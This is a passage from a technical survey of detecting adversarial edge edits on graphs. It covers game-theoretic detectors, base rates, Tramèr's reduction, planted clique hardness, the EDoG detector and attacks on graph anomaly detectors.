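In an example using the counts of dissimilar neighbours, the attacker chooses a count from 0 to 3 and earns a reward equal to the count, while normal users have the clean distribution. One user in five is an attacker, and $c_d$ and $c_{fa}$ are both 4. At equilibrium, the attacker chooses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The defender sets the threshold at 2 with probability 0.25, at 3 with probability 0.25, and otherwise flags nobody, so it flags a count of 2 a quarter of the time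 and a count of 3 half the time. After subtracting the expected penalty for detection, the attacker earns 1 from each count it uses (1 − 0, 2 − 1 and 3 − 2).

No fixed threshold is stable in this example. If the defender flags only counts of 3, the attacker switches to 2. If it flags counts of 2 and 3, the attacker switches to 1, and the alarms at 2 and 3 are then all false, so the defender does better by flagging nobody. The attacker then returns to 3. The random threshold also gives a better guarantee than any fixed one:

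| Detector | Defender's loss against the worst attack |
|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 3.0 |
| Flags counts of 3 | 2.8 |
| Flags counts of 2 or more | 3.4 |
| Flags counts of 1 or more | 6.4 |
| Random threshold | 1.8 |

The random threshold is both the equilibrium detector and the best detector against a worst-case attacker, because the false-alarm cost depends only on the defender's choice. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that this worst-case guarantee holds even if the attacker isn't rational. But the detector catches only 20% of equilibrium attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

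In a further experiment, Dritsoula and colleagues gave the defender a second feature. The defender's payoff rose while the attacker didn't know about the feature, but most of the gain disappeared once the attacker adapted. A detector's results against attackers who are unaware of it can therefore greatly overstate its value.

The assumption that a caught attacker keeps its reward suits cases where detection comes late, such as malicious apps that earn money before a store removes them. It doesn't suit spam filters, as Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't suit a graph defence that deletes flagged edges before classifying the nodes. The proof about thresholds also assumes that the attacker's penalty is the same for every detection.

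Other detection games also lead to randomisation. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) describes a game in which one player may hide a message and the other may look for it, and proves that the game has only a mixed equilibrium. In *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (2026), the detector randomises both its threshold and the number of active sensors.

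### Attackers who pay to look normal

Later games penalize the attack itself. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) studies an attacker who intercepts a user's messages and distorts them before they reach the detector. The attacker wants to avoid detection, but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the original and distorted distributions.

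Their passive detector doesn't know about the attacker and uses the most powerful test for undistorted messages. The attacker's best reply is to make every flagged message less likely by a factor of $e^{-1/\lambda}$ relative to the unflagged ones. If the detector would catch a share $D$ of abnormal users without distortion, it now catches

$$\frac{D\,e^{-1/\lambda}}{D\,e^{-1/\lambda} + 1 - D}.$$

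With $D = 0.9$, the catch rate falls to about 55% when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and to about 6% when $\lambda$ is 0.2. The test is still the most powerful one against the original distribution, but that distribution no longer applies.

Hu and colleagues also analysed a proactive detector, which is designed to account for distortion. The attacker responds by making normal and abnormal messages harder to distinguish. The proactive detector performs better than the passive one, but worse than an ordinary test without an attacker.

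Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, let the attacker choose a distribution, with a larger penalty for some choices than for others. They proved that a mixed equilibrium exists in which the detector is a likelihood-ratio test against the attacker's equilibrium mixture. This detector is the best test against one particular attack distribution, but the defender has to solve the game to find that distribution. If no attack carries a penalty, the game reduces to worst-case testing.

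They prove that if the attacker cannot choose the normal distribution, the error at equilibrium tends to zero as the number of independent samples grows. If a single attack has the lowest cost and the normal distribution is far enough from the other distributions, the attacker eventually concentrates on that attack, and the error falls as fast as in an ordinary test against it.

Their simulations show how much the second condition matters. Normal users toss a fair coin. In one experiment, the attacker's best coin, ignoring detection, had a 90% chance of heads, but the attacker could go as low as 60%. Against the 90% coin, an ordinary test's error would fall by a factor of about 66,000 for every 100 tosses. At the equilibrium, the factor was only about 25, because escaping detection more often could make up for what the attacker lost by using a less obvious coin.

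The detectors in these games can remember everything they observe. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) instead considers a detector with a fixed number of internal states, against an adversary who can see its past states. Under this restriction, the detector with the best worst-case performance is the best only among those that fit in the available memory.

### A high catch rate is not the same as little damage

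Researchers often rank detectors by the share of attacks they catch. At the equilibrium of the two-edge game, where the attacker adds strong edges 40% of the time and the defender inspects them 60% of the time, the catch rate is

$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48.$$

No other detector guarantees less damage, even though this one misses more than half of all attacks. The table compares it with two alternatives. The naive attacker always adds the strong edge because it does the most damage if nobody inspects it, while the informed attacker knows the detector's probabilities and picks the best attack against them.

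| Detector | Naive attacks caught | Damage from naive attacker | Damage from informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspects strong edges | 100% | 0 | 4 |
| Equilibrium detector | 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 3 | 3 |

The detector that always inspects strong edges would rank first in a benchmark of naive attacks, even though it does worst against an informed attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues used adaptive attacks to show that many tests of graph defences have had this problem.

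The fair coin is ideal if the goal is to maximize the guaranteed catch rate. It catches half of all attacks whatever the attacker does, and no detector can guarantee more. The equilibrium detector can guarantee only 40%, because an attacker could add camouflaged edges every time. But a missed strong edge does more damage than a missed camouflaged one, so the defender should accept a lower guaranteed catch rate to minimize the worst-case damage.

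### When attacks are rare

The error of $(1-TV)/2$ assumes that half of all cases are attacks. Real attacks can be much rarer. Suppose 1 edge in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of adversarial edges and flags 5% of clean ones. In a graph with 100,000 edges, it catches 90 of the 100 adversarial edges and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of correct flags is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%.$$

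The same detector looks excellent in a test with equal numbers of genuine and adversarial edges, where its error rate is 7.5% and about 95% of its flags are right. If the tester adds 25 fake edges for every 100 genuine ones, 82% of the flags are still right. For half the flags to be right when 1 edge in 1,000 is adversarial, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

Total error is also a poor measure at this base rate, because the detector is wrong about 5% of edges, while one that never flags anything is wrong about only 0.1%. Similarly, if 1 node in 1,000 were attacked, the detector with the least total error based on the count of dissimilar neighbours would flag a node only when the likelihood ratio exceeded 999. Only a count of 4 would meet that threshold, so the detector would miss 95% of attacks.

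Missing an attack may be much worse than raising a false alarm, and the defender can include this in the test. If a miss costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_{fa}$, the detector with the lowest expected cost flags $x$ when

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} \;>\; \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_m}.$$

The detector with 90% detection and 5% false alarms is better than no detector only if a miss does at least 55.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio may be realistic if an alarm only triggers a quick check by a person, but not if it deletes a genuine edge or blocks an honest customer.

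The base rate also changes the equilibrium. In the example based on Dritsoula and colleagues' game, the defender sometimes flags high counts when 1 user in 5 is an attacker. If the payoffs stay the same but fewer than 1 user in 21 is an attacker, the expected loss from false alarms exceeds the expected gain from detections, even at the highest count. At equilibrium, the defender then never flags anyone, and the attacker always chooses the most rewarding attack.

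## Whether an ideal detector is attainable on graphs

The error bound based on total variation distance applies to a defender who knows the clean and attacked distributions and has unlimited computing time. Someone defending a real graph has neither that knowledge nor unlimited time, and may not know which changes should raise an alarm.

### Is detection easier than classification?

A detector can reject an adversarial input without finding its right label. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, this lets it withstand at most twice the attack budget that a robust classifier can.

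The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of edge edits between two graphs, where an edit adds or removes one edge. Suppose the defender has a classifier for a target node and a detector that can reject the whole graph. The pair is robust to 10 edits on a clean graph $G$ if it accepts $G$ and labels the node correctly, and if it either rejects every other graph within 10 edits of $G$ or labels the node correctly there. A detector that rejects everything fails this test because it also rejects $G$.

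Tramèr turns such a pair into a classifier that never rejects and is robust to 5 edits. On receiving a graph $H$, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $H$. If it accepts, output the label.
2. If it rejects, search all graphs within 5 edits of $H$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that graph.

Suppose the attacker made $H$ from $G$ with at most 5 edits. If the detector accepts $H$, the label is right, because $H$ is within 10 edits of $G$. If it rejects $H$, the search always finds something, because $G$ itself is within 5 edits of $H$. The search may come across a different accepted graph $G''$ first, but

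$$d(G,G'') \;\le\; d(G,H) + d(H,G'') \;\le\; 5 + 5 = 10,$$

so the label of $G''$ is right too. Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect 10 errors in a message can correct 5.

The search is hopeless in practice. The number of graphs within 5 edits of Cora is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{3{,}665{,}278}{i} \approx 5.5\times 10^{30},$$

and a computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 170 trillion years. The reduction therefore gives no usable classifier, but it does limit what a detector can do. If no classifier, however slow, can withstand 5 edits on some set of graphs, no detector can withstand 10 on the same set.

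Tramèr used the result to check published claims for 14 image detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% against perturbations of length 2.9, which implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that length. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

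One could object that a very slow robust classifier might well exist, so the fact that a detector implies one is no reason to doubt the detector. Tramèr answers that image classifiers seem to lack training data more than computing time, and the reduction needs no extra data. That evidence comes from images rather than graphs.

A better reply for graphs is that many attackers can only add edges. For example, an author can add citations to a new paper but can't delete the citations that others have made. The proof then fails, because the search has to delete edges to get back to $G$ and can't tell fake edges from genuine ones. It may arrive at a graph that lacks some genuine edges, and the guarantees of a detector built for added edges don't cover such a graph.

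### Building a detector from a robust classifier

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to 5 edits can be turned into a detector robust to 10. The detector rejects $H$ if any graph within 5 edits of $H$ gets a different label from $H$. If the attacker made 10 edits, undoing half of them gives a graph within 5 edits of both $G$ and $H$. The classifier labels that graph correctly, so if $H$ gets a wrong label, the detector rejects it. The detector also rejects clean graphs on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy without an attack may be only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

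This version takes much less computation when the attacker can only add edges, because the detector only has to try deletions. Suppose the classifier keeps the right label after any three additions and after any three deletions, and the attacker adds six edges. Deleting three of the added edges leaves a graph that is three additions away from $G$, which the classifier labels correctly. Cora has 5,429 edges, so there are about 27 billion ways to delete up to three, compared with about 8 quintillion ways to make three edits of either kind.

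A robustness certificate can replace even this search if the detector rejects whenever the certificate fails. Gosch and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a certificate against three added edges for 69.1% of nodes on Citeseer. The certificate requires a smaller majority for three deletions than for three additions, so it covers the same nodes against deletions. Apart from the certificate's small chance of error, the resulting detector withstands six added edges on at least 69.1% of nodes, though it also rejects some clean nodes. Six edges is still a small budget, but the guarantee also holds against adaptive attacks.

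### When an edit changes the right answer

Suppose two clean graphs are 10 edits apart and the target node's correct label differs between them. No detector can be robust to 10 edits on both. It must accept the second graph with the label that is correct there, but that label is wrong if an attacker made the graph by editing the first. On graphs, this can happen after very few edits because most nodes have few neighbours.

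*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* measures how often this happens in a synthetic model, the contextual stochastic block model. Each node belongs to class A or B with equal probability, and its features come from one of two overlapping bell curves, depending on its class. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are not. The paper treats a node's most likely class as its right label.

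Each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. For a node with $a$ neighbours in A and $b$ in B, the odds are very nearly

$$\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = (\text{odds from the features}) \times 4.2^{\,a-b}.$$

In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a typical A node has three neighbours in A and one in B. Suppose its features favour A by 1.65 to 1, which is typical when the two bell curves are one standard deviation apart. Together, the features and neighbours give odds of about 29 to 1 for A. Adding two B neighbours lowers the odds to 1.65 to 1. Adding a third makes B more likely, by about 2.5 to 1.

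The table gives the share of nodes whose most likely class changed when the attacker connected them to nodes of the other class, with the curves one standard deviation apart.

| Edges added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class changed | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 66.6% |

The paper therefore defines a changed graph as adversarial only if the most likely class stays the same and the classifier goes from right to wrong. If the most likely class changes but the classifier's prediction doesn't, the paper calls the classifier over-robust. In one setting, 30.3% of the robustness measured for a GCN was over-robustness. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced the share to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

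Whether this definition suits a detector depends on what the label stands for. A fraudster who befriends honest customers is still a fraudster, even though the new edges change the best guess about the account. Under the label-aware definition, the most thorough disguises would no longer count as attacks, although fraud investigators most want to catch them.

The alternative is to call an edge adversarial whenever an attacker added it, but then the graph may not contain the information a detector needs. In the example, adding three B neighbours leaves the node with three neighbours in A and four in B. This gives a detector some evidence, because only about 4% of clean nodes in either class have three or more neighbours from the other class. But if the attacker deletes two A neighbours and adds two B neighbours, the node has one neighbour in A and three in B, the same as a typical B node.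 Since its features are also common in both classes, nothing about the node or its immediate neighbourhood shows that it was altered.

The defender's best answer is to say in advance what should raise an alarm, and to collect evidence from outside the graph, such as login records or the dates of new connections. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* proves that, under the label-aware definition, always choosing the most likely class minimises the ordinary error and avoids both adversarial and over-robust mistakes on a newly added node, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict there. But nobody can calculate the most likely class on real graphs, where over-robustness may also be common. On Cora-ML, the typical node with a single neighbour kept its predicted label until a deliberately weak attack had made more than 10 changes.

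### When the best test is too slow to run

Even a defender who knows both distributions exactly may be unable to compute the likelihood ratio. The standard example is the planted clique problem. It starts with a random graph on $n$ nodes, in which each pair shares an edge independently with probability $1/2$. Someone may then pick $k$ nodes at random and connect all of them to one another, forming a clique. The detector has to determine whether this happened.

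Under the planted distribution, each possible position for the clique is equally likely. The likelihood ratio is therefore

$$\frac{p_1(G)}{p_0(G)} = \frac{\text{number of } k\text{-node cliques in } G}{\text{average number in a purely random graph}}.$$

Large cliques almost never arise by chance. The largest one in a random graph has about $2\log_2 n$ nodes, which is about 40 when $n$ is a million. An ideal detector could therefore distinguish a graph of that size with a planted clique of 100 nodes from a random one with almost no error. But the obvious way to look for the clique is to try every set of 100 nodes, and there are about $10^{442}$ of them.

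Fast methods need a much larger clique. The simplest one counts edges. A planted clique adds about $k^2/4$ edges on average, while the number of edges in a random graph varies by about $n/2.8$. The extra edges are detectable only when $k$ is around $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 nodes in a graph of a million.

More refined algorithms have lowered the constant in front of $\sqrt{n}$, but the clique size they need still grows as $\sqrt{n}$. A message-passing method from 2015 finds cliques of about $0.61\sqrt{n}$ nodes in nearly linear time. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, lower this to $0.33\sqrt{n}$ in roughly the time it takes to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices. With a longer running time, an algorithm can reach any fixed constant by guessing a few members of the clique and keeping only the nodes connected to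 all of them. Each correct guess removes about half of the nodes outside the clique but almost none of the clique, which makes the clique easier to find among the remaining nodes. If the clique is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, the number of guesses has to grow without limit as $n$ grows, and the method is no longer fast.

As of November 2026, no polynomial-time algorithm is known below that scale. Cryptographers trust the problem's hardness enough to base encryption on it. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair et al., 2026) constructs a public-key encryption scheme that is secure if planted clique and a second problem are both sufficiently hard. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) proves that many versions of the conjecture are equivalent, including those about finding the clique and those about detecting it.

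The evidence for hardness consists mostly of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail. One family, low-degree polynomials, covers every statistic that combines only a few edges at a time. Researchers had conjectured that, for a broad class of noisy and symmetric problems, no fast algorithm succeeds where these statistics fail. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved this by constructing random graphs in which every small set of edges looks exactly like coin tosses, although a fast algebraic test on the whole graph detects them. The construction depends on a hidden algebraic structure that a planted clique doesn't have, so it weakens one general argument for hardness but doesn't provide an attack on planted clique.

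If the conjecture is true, the loss from limited computing time can be stated exactly. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, proved that for cliques well below $\sqrt{n}$, no efficient test does noticeably better than counting edges, for which

$$\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\approx\; \frac{k^2}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,n}.$$

With $k = 100$ and $n = 10^6$, this is about 0.28 percentage points. At equal priors, the best efficient detector would be wrong about 49.9% of the time, although a detector with unlimited time would almost never be wrong.

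This result applies to a clique placed at random, and a deliberate attacker can do better. Again assuming the conjecture, Nagda and Raghavendra also constructed a different way of planting a clique that reduces the advantage of every efficient test below $1/n^{D}$ for any chosen $D$. The attacker can sample such graphs in polynomial time, and so can feasibly hide a clique that is infeasible to find.

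The planted clique problem does not show that detecting attacks on citation or payment networks is this hard. Half of all pairs share an edge in that problem, but only about 1 pair in 675 does on Cora, so even a small clique of fake citations could stand out. Real graphs also have features, labels and timestamps that a detector could use. The example does show that a small theoretical error does not imply that a usable detector exists.

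### EDoG: an attempt at a general detector

*EDoG* avoids the likelihood ratio altogether. It gives every edge a suspicion score without knowing which attack took place, and combines three components.

- **Link prediction** learns which pairs of nodes normally share an edge, from their features and their positions in the graph. Existing edges that it considers unlikely are suspicious.
- **Graph generation** learns to rebuild small samples of the graph one edge at a time. Each sample consists of a node's surroundings up to two steps away. In one version, link prediction first removes the most suspicious half of the edges, so that the generator trains on cleaner data.
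- **Outlier detection** looks at the mixture of predicted classes around the two ends of an edge, and flags edges in unusually mixed surroundings.

The argument for combining the generator with the outlier detector is that an attacker faces a trade-off between stealth and sparsity. A single added edge doesn't make the neighbourhood look strange, but more than 99% of the samples don't contain it, so the generator learns from nearly clean data. Many edges added to one node make one another look normal. For example, three fake links to papers on another topic suggest that the target belongs to that topic, but they also give the target an oddly mixed neighbourhood, which the outlier detector can recognise.

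Results for the components on Cora partly support this. The scores are AUCs, the probability that a random fake edge looks more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attacker could add as many edges as the target already had, link prediction scored 0.83 on targets with few neighbours but only 0.32 on those with more than 15, while outlier detection rose from 0.43 to 0.91. The full system averages the components and loses much of outlier detection's advantage on the targets with more than 15 neighbours, where it scored only 0.62. A defender who knew the type of attack would do better to choose one component.

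The next table gives the average over Cora, Citeseer and a company's private graph of transaction rules. The Katz index is a simple older method that counts the paths between two nodes and gives shorter ones more weight.

| Attack | Edges added | Targets per dataset | EDoG | Katz index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | 1 | 10 | 0.861 | 0.850 |
| Several edges at the target | Up to its degree | 20 | 0.755 | 0.621 |
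| Several edges elsewhere | Up to the target's degree | 6 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Attack on the whole graph | Up to 5% of all edges | None | 0.728 | 0.696 |

The abstract of *EDoG* reports an AUC above 0.8 against four unseen attacks, but only two of the four averages are that high. The private dataset also raises the averages. Against the attack on the whole graph, EDoG scored 0.97 on that dataset but 0.52 on Citeseer, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Each dataset has only 6 to 20 targets, so EDoG's small leads over the Katz index could easily be due to chance.

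Genuine edges far outnumber fake ones, so in a graph with 5,429 edges, a detector with an AUC of 0.861 still ranks about 750 genuine edges, on average, as more suspicious than the single fake one.

Another test added random edges, which a detector of malicious changes should treat like any other edges. EDoG scored between 10% and 52% on Cora, where 50% means it treated random edges the same as others and lower values mean it rated them as more likely to be malicious. It was less prone to flag random edges than two older methods, but it still tends to flag edges because they are unusual, whether or not anyone added them to do harm.

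### The adaptive test

*EDoG* also tests detection against an attacker who knows the detector, a check that many defences for classifiers lacked. This attacker runs the detector on the clean graph, scores every possible new edge, and adds only edges from the least suspicious quarter. In most cases the restriction cut the attack's success rate by more than half.

That is useful evidence of a burden on the attacker, but the attack is far from a best reply. Adding edges changes the suspicion scores, and the attacker doesn't recompute them. The limit of one quarter is also arbitrary, and an attacker might do more damage by accepting a slightly higher risk for a much more effective edge. A stronger attack would weigh the damage edges do against their final suspicion scores. The test's success rate also counts every attack that fooled the classifier, including any the detector would have caught,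 so it can't show how much undetected damage is possible.

### Attacks on graph anomaly detectors

Research on anomaly detection shows what can happen when attackers target the detector. Anomaly detectors look for unusual nodes, such as fraudulent accounts, instead of edited edges. One established detector, OddBall, compares the number of nodes in each node's immediate neighbourhood with the number of edges there. In ordinary networks, the two numbers follow a regular curve. A node far from the curve may be the centre of a star, with neighbours that aren't connected to one another, or part of a near-clique.

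Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, study poisoning attacks that change a graph's edges. For example, an account chosen to spread misinformation could add or drop friends until its neighbourhood looks ordinary. Because the detector fits its model of normal behaviour to the altered graph, the same edits can also shift the standard applied to the account. The paper develops effective attacks on both OddBall and detectors based on graph neural networks.

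Attackers may not need access to the node they want to hide. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) describes an attack that changes the readings of a few influential sensors around the target but not those of the target itself, so securing only the target does not prevent it. On three datasets, the attack reduced the detector's F1 score (which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are right) by 36% to 50% on average. The detector missed real anomalies and reported false ones.

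Newer detectors, like classifiers, can be hardened with adversarial training. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests a detector on graphs of computers and the traffic between them. Attackers added up to 20 traffic flows from compromised machines, or up to 1,000 new nodes. Training on mild attacks also made the detector more robust to severe ones. The heaviest traffic attacks were sometimes easier to detect than lighter ones, because many malicious flows form a recognisable pattern. This fits the trade-off behind EDoG, although the task is different and the scores aren't comparable.

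### Raising the attacker's cost

An imperfect detector can make attacks unprofitable, particularly when paired with a robust classifier. Suppose a detector flags each fake edge with 30% probability. If one edge is enough to fool the classifier, the attacker escapes 70% of the time. If a more robust classifier forces the attacker to add five edges, and the detector flags each one independently, the attacker escapes only $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$ of the time. If an attack costs 30 to prepare and earns 100 when it escapes detection, its expected profit falls from 40 to −13.

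The independence assumption matters because several fake edges can make one another look genuine. The defender also has to check false alarms, but detection can lead investigators to the account that created a flagged edge, which a robust classifier can't do.

Detectors may already limit some attacks. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that attacks that change existing edges and features are less practical because they need special access and easily trigger alarms. Its attack adds new nodes instead. A detector that blocks one kind of change can therefore push attackers towards another, and how much this helps the defender depends on what the other kind requires. In the paper's network intrusion experiments, new nodes had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100.
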